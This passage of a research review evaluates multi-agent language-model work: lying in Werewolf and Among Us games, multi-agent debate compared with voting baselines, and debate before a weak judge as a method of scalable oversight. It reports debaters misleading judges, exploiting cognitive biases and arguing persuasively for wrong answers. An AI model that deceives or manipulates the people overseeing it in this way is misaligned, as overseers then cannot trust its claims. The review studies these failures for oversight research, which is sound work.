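A loss is just as ambiguous, because a model may be unable to lie or unwilling to. Evil players in *AvalonBench* often revealed their own identity, which Light and colleagues treat as a mistake because the prompt discouraged it. But the prompt also included the instruction "do not pretend to be other roles throughout the game", so a player that revealed its identity may have been following instructions. Game Arena's prompt makes the team's victory the goal, and a werewolf can hardly pursue that goal honestly.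 The results are therefore weak evidence of whether a model would lie without such a goal.

### Checking statements instead of outcomes

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues tried several measures besides winning, such as how often important roles survive and how accurately players vote. Scores on these measures barely differed between models. A good player may sacrifice itself for the team or vote with the majority to avoid attention, so neither survival nor votes reliably show what it believed.

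Other researchers examine what the players wrote. In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) asked each speaker in eight-player Werewolf to report privately whether its statement was deceptive. The paper's summary gives the rate as 31% of werewolves' turns, but the detailed results show 56 of 74 statements (76%). Villagers, who have much less reason to lie, labelled 107 of their 150 statements deceptive (71%). The speakers seem to have counted caution and withholding information as deception, so these labels can't be used to measure lying.

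In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) classified the dialogue from 1,100 games of Among Us, in which hidden impostors kill crew members who are trying to finish tasks. The impostors mostly used vague or hedged statements and rarely told outright lies. They were more deceptive under suspicion, but deception was not reliably linked to winning, and the number of impostors mattered far more. Every player was Llama 3.2, so stronger models may behave differently, but the study shows that a deceptive side can win often for reasons other than its deception.

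A player's role is a poor guide to whether a statement is false. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), a model judge checked Werewolf statements separately from the speaker's role and found no falsehood in many of the werewolves' statements. In *Tells of a Lying Machine*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared 5,404 statements by ordinary werewolves and villagers without checking whether they were true. Werewolves expressed both certainty and uncertainty slightly more often. When the researchers told models that they were werewolves but gave them a villager's goal for speaking, the models still expressed more certainty. A program trained to spot such language might therefore detect the assigned role rather than lying.

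Researchers need to test gullibility separately. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) uses completed Werewolf games to measure how accusations change models' beliefs, so different models can judge the same messages. Game Arena's public logs would allow a similar test with stronger players. The logs also include each player's private reasoning beside its public message, so researchers could look for werewolves whose messages contradict that reasoning and check whether those lies changed any votes.

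## Multi-agent debate: does discussion improve answers?

In multi-agent debate, several model instances discuss a question that usually has a known answer. Unlike players in Werewolf, who argue to win, they are all prompted to find the answer. Researchers can score a debate by checking its final answer, which is much simpler than dividing credit within a team. Choosing what to compare the debate with is harder, because it makes several times as many model calls as a single answer does. Much of the improvement that researchers first attributed to discussion also appears when a model answers several times without discussion and the most common answer is used.

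### Three agents and two rounds

In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) mostly used three agents, all copies of the GPT-3.5 model then behind ChatGPT. In the first round, each agent answers the question alone. Each agent then receives the other agents' answers and reasoning, along with a request to update its own answer. This step can repeat, but most experiments stopped after two rounds.

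In one example with two agents, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent added 175, 140 and 280 to get the correct answer, 595. The other made an algebra mistake and got 225. After reading the correct solution, it fixed the number of rubies but miscounted the emeralds and answered 560. It reached 595 in the next round.

Debate came first on every task:

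| Task | Single answer | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0% | 69.0% | 81.8% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 81.0% | 85.0% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 63.9% | not tested | 71.1% |
| Facts in biographies | 66.0% | not tested | 73.8% |
| Legal chess moves | 29.3% | not tested | 45.2% |

Du and colleagues also describe cases in which every agent was wrong at first but the group reached the right answer, which a vote on the first answers could not have produced. In other cases the agents agreed on a wrong answer and confidently confirmed it.

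Debate clearly does better than a single answer, but its advantage over a vote is less clear. On GSM8K, debate beat the vote by 4 percentage points on 100 problems, and each score has a standard error of nearly 4 points. The vote also seems to have used only the first-round answers, so it used about half as many model calls as the debate. Du and colleagues left the vote out of the last three tasks because they considered the answers hard to compare. That is true of biographies, but MMLU is multiple choice, so counting votes would have been easy.

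### What the same budget buys without discussion

Self-consistency, which takes the most common of several independent answers from one model, can improve accuracy considerably. Suppose a model gets any question right 70% of the time and its errors are independent. The majority of three answers is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

Voting therefore adds 8.4 points without any discussion. But a debate with three agents and two rounds makes six calls, as many as a vote over six independent answers, which is right 83.7% of the time when ties are broken at random. A debate that scored 82% would do better than the vote over three answers but worse than the vote over six.

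This calculation assumes that all wrong answers are the same. In arithmetic they often differ, which makes voting more accurate, because two right answers can then beat three different wrong ones.

Majority voting helps less when the answers tend to be wrong on the same questions. Suppose the model still averages 70%, but it gets half the questions right 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time. The majority of three answers is then right 97.2% of the time on the easier half and 50% on the harder half, or 73.6% overall. If the model always answers the same 70% of questions correctly and always fails the rest, voting doesn't improve accuracy.

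Giving debate and self-consistency the same number of calls doesn't equalize their computation, because agents in a debate also have to read each other's answers. The fair comparison therefore gives both methods the same number of tokens, to test whether discussion uses the extra computation better than asking the same question again.

### The re-tests

Four later studies compared debate with stronger alternatives. *Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 on seven question sets and recorded each method's cost. *Rethinking the Bounds of LLM Reasoning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested the same model family on three reasoning tasks, with and without a worked example in the prompt. *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025; later retitled *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*) compared five debate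 methods on nine benchmarks with four models, allowing about six model calls per question. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) had five agents debate questions from seven benchmarks.

The table gives results for Du and colleagues' procedure, except in the last two rows, which use each model's best debate variant:

| Re-test | Questions and model | Debate | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smit and colleagues | MedQA (medical exams), GPT-3.5, best settings | 64% | Self-consistency, 60% |
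| Smit and colleagues | MMLU medical topics, GPT-3.5, best settings | 73% | Self-consistency, 78% |
| Wang and colleagues | Average of three tasks, GPT-3.5 | 73.9% | One answer, 75.6% (both with a worked example) |
| Zhang and colleagues | MMLU, GPT-4o-mini | 74.7% | Self-consistency, 82.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | MATH (competition problems), GPT-4o-mini | 75.4% | Self-consistency, 74.0% |
| Choi and colleagues | Average of seven benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B | 73.8% | Vote on first answers, 76.9% |
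| Choi and colleagues | Average of seven benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B | 69.9% | Vote on first answers, 72.4% |

Some of the early advantage of debate came from weak prompts for the single model. Without a worked example, Wang and colleagues measured 67.4% accuracy for a single answer and 71.7% for a three-agent debate. Adding the example raised the single answer by 8.2 points and the debate by only 2.2, which put the single answer slightly ahead. That lead is small enough to be noise, since two of the three tasks had only 100 questions. But the worked example improved accuracy at least as much as debate did, and it takes much less computation.

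Zhang and colleagues found something similar when they compared five debate methods with a single answer from chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step. No method did significantly better than that answer in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. With GPT-4o-mini, the debates beat a single answer without that prompting in 34 of 45 comparisons, which reproduces the early claim but shows that it depended heavily on the baseline.

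This comparison is somewhat unfair to debate, though, because Zhang and colleagues ran a version of Du and colleagues' procedure that did not explicitly ask the agents to reason step by step. On MMLU, GPT-4o-mini scored 65.3% with a plain answer, 74.7% with debate and 80.7% with one step-by-step (chain-of-thought) answer. Telling the debaters to reason step by step improved their results, so part of the gap comes from the prompt. Zhang and colleagues also write that the procedure did worse than chain-of-thought on all nine benchmarks with this model, but in their table it scores higher on both mathematics sets.

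Debate's weaker results are harder to dismiss when methods are compared by the computation they use. When Zhang and colleagues used more tokens for self-consistency, its accuracy rose, while the debate methods either failed to improve reliably or remained less accurate with a similar number of tokens. In Choi and colleagues' experiment, voting on five answers per question beat the debates behind the two averages in the table, which used fifteen.

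Mathematics accounts for most of voting's advantage, at least for Qwen, which scored 99% on arithmetic by voting and 76% after two rounds of debate. On the five benchmarks without mathematics, Qwen averaged 70.3% with debate and 69.1% with voting. With Llama, voting stayed ahead on the same five, by 66.1% to 64.6%. The two methods are therefore close outside mathematics, where the main argument for voting is that it takes less computation. Oddly, debate hurt Qwen's accuracy most on arithmetic, where Du and colleagues saw one of their largest gains. The models and prompts differed, so either result may be specific to its set-up.

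Debates lose accuracy when agents abandon right answers. Wang and colleagues call this wrong answer propagation and describe it as the most common mistake in discussions. Zhang and colleagues counted both corrections and new errors, and found that the methods that fixed the most wrong answers also overturned many right ones, while more cautious methods did less of both. In one of their transcripts, three agents were asked what a person having fun feels. Two chose "pleasure" and one chose "laughter". After reading each other's answers, all three switched, so the majority answer changed from "pleasure" to "laughter" without any new information.

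The newer *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) is more favourable to debate. It reports that Du and colleagues' procedure beat single-agent baselines on most datasets, but versions that made agents take opposing sides did worse and sometimes fell below those baselines. The baselines were one plain answer and one step-by-step answer, so the comparison didn't give the single agent the same computing budget as the debating agents.

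### Why discussion might leave accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, an agent has a weight for each possible answer and picks an answer with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, it reads the group's answers, including its own, and adds 1 to an answer's weight every time that answer appears.

Suppose three agents each start with a weight of 7 on the right answer and 3 on a wrong one, so each is right 70% of the time. Their three answers will include 2.1 right ones on average. The expected share of weight on the right answer after one round is therefore

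(7 + 2.1) / (10 + 3) = 0.7

In a particular debate the share changes, rising to 10/13 (0.77) if all three answers were right and falling to 7/13 (0.54) if all three were wrong. But the changes average to zero in this round and in every later one, a property that makes the process a martingale.

Discussion can make the final vote worse even though each agent's expected accuracy stays the same. Before the discussion, the agents err independently, and their vote is right 78.4% of the time. Afterwards, they lean toward the same answer because they have all read the same three answers, and a new vote would be right 78.0% of the time. If the agents were easier to sway, with starting weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the new vote would be right only 74.5% of the time.

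The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that an agent's peers are, on average, as likely to be right as the agent itself, which is reasonable for copies of one model. The second, much stronger assumption is that agents only count answers, so a right answer has no more influence than a wrong one, however good the argument for it. This rules out persuasion by better arguments, which is how debate is supposed to work. In the treasure chest example, the count was one against one, and the agent with the wrong answer changed its mind after reading a correct calculation.

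So the theorem shows that debate improves accuracy only if right answers are more persuasive than wrong ones, and experiments have to determine whether they are. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, the agents' average accuracy hardly changed from round to round, so for these small models right answers seem to have been little more persuasive than wrong ones. Du and colleagues' arithmetic result fits the theorem's model much less well.

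Choi and colleagues also tested giving right answers an advantage. When the software stopped agents from changing an answer once it was right, Qwen's average rose above 82%. This method can't be used in practice because it requires knowing the answers already. Two usable versions use the majority answer instead. In one, agents keep an answer that matches the previous round's majority, and in the other they adopt the majority answer 30% of the time. These raised the average for two-round debates from about 73% to 76%, still slightly below the 76.9% from a single vote with no debate.

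An agent's confidence might offer another way to favour right answers. Keramati, Cheok and colleagues studied debates about essay scores in *The Confident Liar* (June 2026). A Constructor argues for a score range, and an Auditor looks for flaws in the argument. They measured confidence from the probability the model gave to each token it wrote, and had another model judge the reasoning. The Constructor's confidence separated seriously flawed reasoning from the rest with an AUROC of 0.804, meaning that a randomly chosen seriously flawed argument had lower confidence than a randomly chosen one without serious flaws about 80% of the time, where chance is 50%. The Auditor's AUROC was only 0.634.

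That difference is awkward for debate, because the critic's objections are the ones that most need weighing. The evidence is also indirect, since the confidence figures predict a model judge's opinion of the reasoning, which may not match whether the final answer is correct. The results so far cover only essay scoring, but the researchers have proposed tests on mathematics and factual questions.

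### Mixed models, tuned settings and harder tasks

Defenders of debate have argued that the re-tests used it badly. One common complaint is that copies of a single model tend to make the same mistakes, so agents built on different models should be better at correcting each other's errors. Du and colleagues tried this on 20 GSM8K problems. Google's Bard solved 11 alone, ChatGPT solved 14 alone, and the two solved 17 when they debated, though 20 problems are too few to show much.

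Wang and colleagues had Bard, ChatGPT and Gemini Pro discuss the same three tasks under two procedures. Without a worked example, the groups averaged 76.1% and 76.9%, compared with 74.4% for Gemini Pro alone. With the example, they averaged 78.4% and 78.7%, compared with 78.6% for Gemini Pro alone. In the one task analysed round by round, the weaker models improved while Gemini Pro stayed at about the same level. Mixed debate may therefore mostly bring weaker models up to the level of the strongest, which is of little use when the strongest model can be asked directly.

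Zhang and colleagues ran the largest test of mixing models in a debate, sending each call at random to GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B. With this mix, Du and colleagues' procedure averaged 76.7% over the nine benchmarks, compared with 74.3% using only GPT-4o-mini and 69.9% using only Llama. Mixing also beat the better single model in two of the other three debate methods. These results are decent evidence that using different models improves debates.

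The result is weaker evidence for using mixed debates. Zhang and colleagues emphasise the improvement over the average of the two models, but someone with access to both would use the better one. GPT-4o-mini averages 77.0% on the same nine benchmarks when it answers once with step-by-step reasoning, slightly more than the mixed debate. A vote over independent answers from both models, using the same amount of computation, would show whether discussion adds anything beyond the benefit of combining different models.

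Smit and colleagues make a good case that debate is sensitive to its settings. They added "you should agree with the other agents X% of the time" to the prompt and varied X. In the Multi-Persona method, a "devil" agent normally disputes an "angel" agent's answer before a judge decides. On 376 medical exam questions, raising the agreement level improved Multi-Persona's accuracy by about 15%. With X set to 90, Multi-Persona went from the worst method on the full MedQA set to the best, ahead of self-consistency.

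The 376 questions were a subset of MedQA, so the researchers had partly tuned the setting on the test itself. A devil that agrees 90% of the time also provides little debate. The best setting depended on the task as well, since more disagreement worked better on 50 arithmetic puzzles designed to have tempting wrong answers. The 90% setting also worked for GPT-4 but not for Mixtral. When Smit and colleagues chose each method's settings using other datasets, self-consistency and Medprompt, a method that combines worked examples with voting, did best on the medical questions. Debate may do best with the right settings, but a user would need to find them for each new task.

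The idea that debate helps more on harder tasks is mostly untested. Zhang and colleagues suggest that typical benchmark questions need only one piece of knowledge, which leaves the agents nothing to combine. Smit and colleagues expected debate to do well on difficult reasoning questions but found no advantage. However, their hardest set, graduate-level science questions, was a poor test of the idea because GPT-3.5 scored close to the 25% chance level with every method.

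A few results are more promising. When Choi and colleagues gave Qwen agents roles such as doctor and psychologist, debate scored 84.2% on medical questions and voting scored 82.4%. With a similar mix of roles on school mathematics, however, voting scored 93.7% and debate 89.0%. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a collaborative design detects errors better than earlier designs, in which competing agents may mislead and consensus-seeking agents may drop useful objections.

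Zhang and colleagues found that AgentVerse, one of the methods they tested, solved 85.6% of the problems in a standard programming set, compared with 78.1% for a single step-by-step answer. But AgentVerse also runs the code and shows the agents the results. A failed run gives them evidence against a program, however persuasively any of them argues for it, so the gain probably comes more from the testing than from the discussion.

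Debate could also be useful where answers can't be counted, as with biographies or summaries, but there is little evidence for this. In Choi and colleagues' test on news summaries, scores barely changed over three rounds.

None of the four re-tests used a model trained to reason at length before answering. Such models already check and revise their own work, which may leave less for a debate to correct, but they may also be better at recognising a sound argument.

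### A dozen design choices

Two studies of "multi-agent debate" may be testing quite different procedures. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, a review from July 2026, examined 141 studies containing 151 debate designs. They found that each design involves about a dozen choices, which papers often leave unstated. Even if each choice had only two options, there would be 4,096 possible designs. Most researchers use a small corner of that space:

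| Choice | Most common option | Share of designs |
|---|---|---|
| Models in a debate | All agents use the same one | 81.5% |
| Who reads whom | Everyone reads everyone | 72.2% |
| Changes to who reads whom | None during the debate | 88.7% |
| What agents pass on | Their full messages | 86.1% |
| Memory | The current debate only | 94.7% |
| Timing | All agents answer at once | 47.0% |
| Final decision | Majority vote | 46.4% of the 97 with a stated rule |

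Motger and colleagues conclude that this common design became standard by convention, since few studies have compared it with the alternatives. They classified the procedures without running them, so their review doesn't show that the design is bad.

Other experiments show that the way a debate is set up can matter more than the difference between debating and voting. In Choi and colleagues' results for Qwen, two-round debates averaged 73.8% when every agent read every other agent's answer, 73.3% when each agent read only some of the others, and 65.5% when a central agent combined the answers after each round. A single answer scored 72.1%, so a researcher who had tried only the central version would have concluded that debate does much worse. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) compared ways of reaching the final decision. Requiring consensus improved performance by 2.8% on knowledge tasks, while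 voting improved it by 13.2% on reasoning tasks.

Pooling published results doesn't correct for their weak baselines. An earlier survey, Tillmann's *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025), accurately reflects the claims of many papers when it reports that multi-agent systems often outperform single agents but use more computation. Motger and colleagues add that studies rarely report accuracy together with tokens or running time. Without those figures, readers can't work out how a vote using the same amount of computation would have done.

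### Turn-taking and moral verdicts

Researchers seldom control speaking order, according to Motger and colleagues. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, tested its effect directly. They took 1,000 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing those on which commenters disagreed most. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated who was to blame, in pairs or all together. The models had up to four rounds to agree on one of five verdicts, such as that the writer was at fault or that nobody was. With additional runs on open models, the study covers more than 30,000 debates.

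When two models answered at the same time and then read each other's verdicts, GPT-4.1 almost never gave way:

| Pair | Changed its first verdict | Changed its first verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Claude | GPT-4.1, 3.1% | Claude, 28.2% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | GPT-4.1, 0.6% | Gemini, 41.2% |
| Claude and Gemini | Claude, 34.1% | Gemini, 33.3% |

GPT-4.1 and Gemini disagreed at first but later reached agreement on 290 disputes. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in only six debates, so in at least 284 of the 290 the agreed verdict was the one GPT-4.1 had started with. GPT-4.1 was also more lenient at first, clearing the writer in about 85% of these disputes, while Gemini did so in about half. The final verdicts therefore mostly reflect which model changed its verdict less often, though someone who read only those verdicts might take them for a compromise.

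The pattern changed when the models spoke in turn. GPT-4.1 and Gemini followed the verdicts they had already seen much more readily than Claude did, and the speaking order strongly affected their decisions. Calling GPT-4.1 stubborn or compliant based on either format alone would therefore be misleading, and a benchmark that ranks models by how they argue could have the same problem.

The disputes have no correct answers, so the experiment can't show which format gives better judgments. It does show that agreement means less when models speak in turn. The second speaker reads the first speaker's verdict before giving its own, so a shared verdict in the first round may be one opinion repeated. Anyone who wants independent opinions from several models should collect their first verdicts before letting them read each other's.

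## Debate before a judge: does winning track truth?

The agents in Du and colleagues' debates all look for the right answer. In another design, two models defend opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. Researchers study this design as a way to supervise AI systems when people can't check the answers unaided. It can work only if the debater with the correct answer usually wins.

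### A proposal for supervising stronger systems

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems by having them debate each other. Two agents answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judges which gave the most true, useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each agent gains by exposing the other's errors. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

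Counting primes shows how a weak judge could settle a hard question. Suppose Alice claims that there are 7 primes from 1 to 16, when there are 6. She has to split her total between the two halves, and says 4 and 3. The true numbers are 4 and 2, so Bob disputes the upper half. Alice splits that half, Bob disputes the false part, and they continue until, after four splits in total, she is claiming that 15 is prime. The judge has only had to add small numbers and check whether 15 is prime. For a billion numbers, about 30 splits would be enough.

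Irving and colleagues show that, with perfect debaters, a judge limited to quick calculations could settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which includes perfect play in many board games. Without a debate, the same judge could settle only problems whose answers come with a proof that is quick to check. But ordinary arguments rarely split so neatly into claims a judge can check, and Irving and colleagues acknowledge that whether lies are harder to defend in practice is an empirical question.

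Their own experiment used images of handwritten digits. Two agents argued for different digits by revealing pixels to a classifier that saw nothing else. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels. The agents could choose which pixels to show but couldn't fake them, and later experiments with language models often have a similar safeguard.

### Debates about stories the judge can't read

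In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used questions about science-fiction stories, each with one correct and one tempting wrong answer. Two GPT-4-Turbo debaters argued for three rounds, with at most 150 words per turn. Only the debaters, not the judge, had access to the story. Software marked which of their quotations appeared in the text.

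The main comparison was with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. The adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time.

| What the judge had | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| A single adviser | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 93% | 89% (from an earlier study) |

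Debate clearly helped both kinds of judge. Judges were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser, but this is weaker evidence for debate than it looks, because a judge who always believed the adviser would be right only 50% of the time. The improvement over no help at all is stronger evidence, although some of it comes from the debaters showing the judge parts of the story.

Khan and colleagues also tested whether judges are more accurate when debaters are more persuasive. They made debaters more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model predicted the judge would like best. They then rated 20 debaters in a tournament in which each argued both sides. The judge was more accurate when two copies of a highly rated debater argued against each other than when two copies of a weaker one did.

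In a debate between copies, the judge's accuracy equals the correct side's win rate. An accuracy of 76% means holding the correct answer was worth about 200 Elo points to a debater. This advantage grew as debaters became more persuasive. With a single adviser, however, greater persuasiveness made the judge less accurate. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models already argued well for correct answers, so selecting for persuasiveness mostly improved their arguments for wrong ones. In a debate, an equally persuasive opponent can answer those arguments.

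When human judges got a debate wrong, it was usually because the debater on the correct side made a weak case, often with badly chosen quotations. Better debaters might therefore improve judges' accuracy further, at least where there is a text to quote.

### When the judge can see everything

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine tasks. In three of them, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In the other six, on subjects such as mathematics, science and logic, the judge saw everything the debaters saw and was at a disadvantage only if it was a weaker model. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and the single adviser.

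Debate beat the single adviser on every type of task, but the comparison with a judge answering alone was mixed:

| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Text questions with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Debate no better | Debate worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate slightly better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Debate better | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Debate better | Debate worse |

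Giving the judge the article worked better than any debate about it. These results suggest that much of the benefit in Khan and colleagues' experiment came from access to the story, and less from hearing both sides.

The link between debaters' persuasiveness and judges' accuracy was also weaker. Judges were somewhat more accurate with more persuasive debaters when the debaters had an article to quote, but persuasiveness made little difference otherwise.

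Kenton and colleagues found a clearer advantage for debate when the stronger model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. A single adviser convinced the judge about equally often whether it was right or wrong. With an opponent present, the judge caught far more of the wrong answers but also rejected more of the right ones. On text questions with nothing hidden, the stronger model chose correctly 84% of the time, so a judge who always agreed with it would score 84%. A debate can therefore expose more errors without raising overall accuracy.

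*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. In its experiments, one model solves a programming or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees with the solution, and a weaker judge that can see the whole problem decides whether the solution is correct. Neither the solver nor the critic has to defend an answer it considers wrong. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and made no difference in the other two.

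In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Neither was true in the other two pairings. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation is plausible, since a critic that is no more accurate than the judge has little to add. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, so the back-and-forth of a debate may matter less than an independent check.

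### People as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) studied 507 people judging claims about little-known science and technology. About half the participants in each condition started with a false belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the basic debate condition and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser.

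The rise is statistically significant, but the evidence that debate beats an adviser is weaker than it appears. The percentages imply 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the adviser group, so the final gap of 9 points has a margin of error of about 15 points. The debate group also started 10 points lower, which left it more room to improve. Its final accuracy isn't clearly above the 50% expected from guessing.

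Model judges gave mixed results. When the prompt assigned no belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79% (possibly by chance), and that of the small Gemma 3 4B fell from 72% to 48%. The larger models started out answering most questions correctly, so their results aren't directly comparable with those of people who started below 50%. In other runs the prompt assigned the model a false belief, and a model that sticks to it may be following instructions.

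*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, a 2025 study of claims about Covid and climate, reports that a single adviser helped model judges when it was right and badly misled them when it was wrong. Debate had steadier effects, which is a reason to prefer it even when average accuracy is similar. However, GPT-4o's verdicts depended partly on whether the correct side spoke first.

Human judges also respond to style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each judged a debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used rhetoric designed to exploit a bias, such as a liking for jargon. The rhetoric moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The study included only rhetoric that had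 already swayed at least one model judge, so ordinary debates may show a smaller effect.

### Three kinds of debate about errors

Chen and colleagues used debate to decide whether an answer from GPT-4 contained a mistake. In the revised version of their 2025 paper, they compare three kinds of debate. In competitive debate, each model has to persuade the judge of its assigned verdict. In consensus-seeking debate, which follows Du and colleagues, the models revise their answers towards agreement. In collaborative debate, the models defend opposite verdicts but are prompted to fill gaps in each other's arguments and accept correct points.

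The score is F2, which rewards finding errors more than avoiding false alarms:

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

P is the share of flagged answers that contain an error, and R is the share of all errors that the judge flags. The table gives averages over three tasks, multiplied by 100. The first model in each pair also acts as the judge.

| Debaters | Stronger model alone | Competitive | Consensus-seeking | Collaborative |
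|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B | 82.2 | 56.4 | 85.0 | 86.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o-mini | 82.2 | 80.2 | 85.5 | 86.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini and Mistral Small | 82.2 | 34.0 | 75.0 | 79.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Small | 81.7 | 63.6 | 78.6 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1 | 82.2 | 24.9 | 79.2 | 82.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek-R1 | 81.7 | 57.0 | 81.6 | 84.7 |

Chen and colleagues write in their summary that competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points below the stronger single model for four of the six pairs. Their detailed results, shown here, give losses of 2 to 57 points across all six. They also write that consensus-seeking debate scores near the average of its two members, but in these results it always scored above that average, and it beat both members when they were evenly matched.

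In the transcripts, debaters misrepresented the task's requirements and made overconfident claims, which may explain why competitive debate did badly. The set-up also worked against it, because the models debated even when their first answers agreed, so one had to attack a verdict both had reached. The collaborative procedure skips those debates. When Chen and colleagues let competitive debate skip them too, it improved but still did worse than collaborative debate on every pair.

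The choice of score makes all of these results harder to interpret. About 62% of the answers contained an error, so a program that flagged every answer would have a precision of 0.62 and a recall of 1, for an F2 of about 89, higher than any model or debate in the table. A method can therefore gain points by making the judge flag more answers, without making it better at telling good answers from bad ones. Competitive debate sharply reduced the share of errors that the judge flagged, and F2 gives missed errors a heavy weight.

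### Why a debate can be uninformative

Chen and colleagues use game theory to explain why competitive debate fails. In economics, cheap talk means messages that don't directly affect anyone's payoff. A competitive debater gains from a favourable verdict whether or not it is true. If the arguments available to each debater don't depend on the truth, then neither does each debater's best argument, and the judge can learn nothing from hearing it.

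Suppose a judge thinks there is a 60% chance that an answer contains an error. One debater always argues confidently for "error", and the other always argues just as confidently for "no error". The judge should ignore them both and say "error", which will be right 60% of the time. Since the judge ignores the debaters, neither can gain by writing something else. This is called a babbling equilibrium, because the messages carry no information.

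Now suppose the debater defending the true verdict can produce a decisive quotation 80% of the time, the other debater never can, and software checks the quotations. The judge is right whenever a quotation appears and 60% of the time otherwise, so its overall accuracy is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 92%. The debaters still care only about winning, but the honest debater has a reason to provide proof because a sensible judge will respond to it.

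This is one way to reconcile the argument with Khan and colleagues' results, since their debaters could cite verified quotations and the correct side usually had better ones. Chen and colleagues note more generally that their theorem concerns the worst equilibrium. It shows that competition alone doesn't guarantee any improvement, but debaters may still happen to be informative in some experiments.

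The theorem doesn't explain losses of up to 57 points, though. A perfectly rational judge can always ignore the debate, so even in the worst equilibrium it does as well as it would without a debate. To do much worse, a judge has to believe misleading arguments, and Chen and colleagues accept that real judges do.

Other theorists have tried to design rules that exclude bad equilibria. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes games in which the debater with the correct answer can always get a higher expected payoff if the judge follows a suitable checking procedure. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) counts a set of rules as successful only if every equilibrium leads to correct answers on almost all questions. Rules that allow babbling fail that test, even if they often work in practice.

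### How much the collaborative theory explains

In Chen and colleagues' theory, a collaborative debater's payoff is the amount of information its message gives the judge about the truth. They prove that collaborative debate is at least as good as the other two kinds they compare. But they evaluate competitive debate by its worst equilibrium and the others by their best, so the ranking partly follows from the definitions.

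The experiments also don't give any model these payoffs. The collaborative prompt assigns each debater a verdict to defend and calls for "collaborative truth-seeking". The debater must provide two to four tests that could settle the question and apply them to both sides. It must also include quotations, the opponent's strongest point, a possible flaw in its own case and a confidence level. A model may comply because it has learned to follow instructions. The competitive debaters weren't trained to win either. The experiments therefore compare prompts, and the theory is at most a reason to expect one prompt to work better. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on prompting and suggest training debaters with a reward for informative messages.

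The collaborative prompt seems to help somewhat. Over ten runs, it beat the stronger single model by 2.6 and 2.1 points on the two evenly matched pairs, and it still beat self-consistency when both used the same number of tokens. Removing the quotation checks, confidence levels and self-criticism lowered the average score only slightly, which suggests that the instruction to collaborate matters more than these details. But with two copies of GPT-4o-mini as debaters, the prompt did worse than GPT-4o-mini alone, so it needs models that make different mistakes.

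*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a similar idea, with less favourable results. Two advisers worked through their disagreement step by step. This beat debate by 6.3% with the weakest judge but did worse than debate by 3.7% and 2.8% with two stronger ones. Collaboration may suit judges who can't follow a complicated argument, while better judges can learn from watching each side attack the other.

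### What a debater's win rate measures

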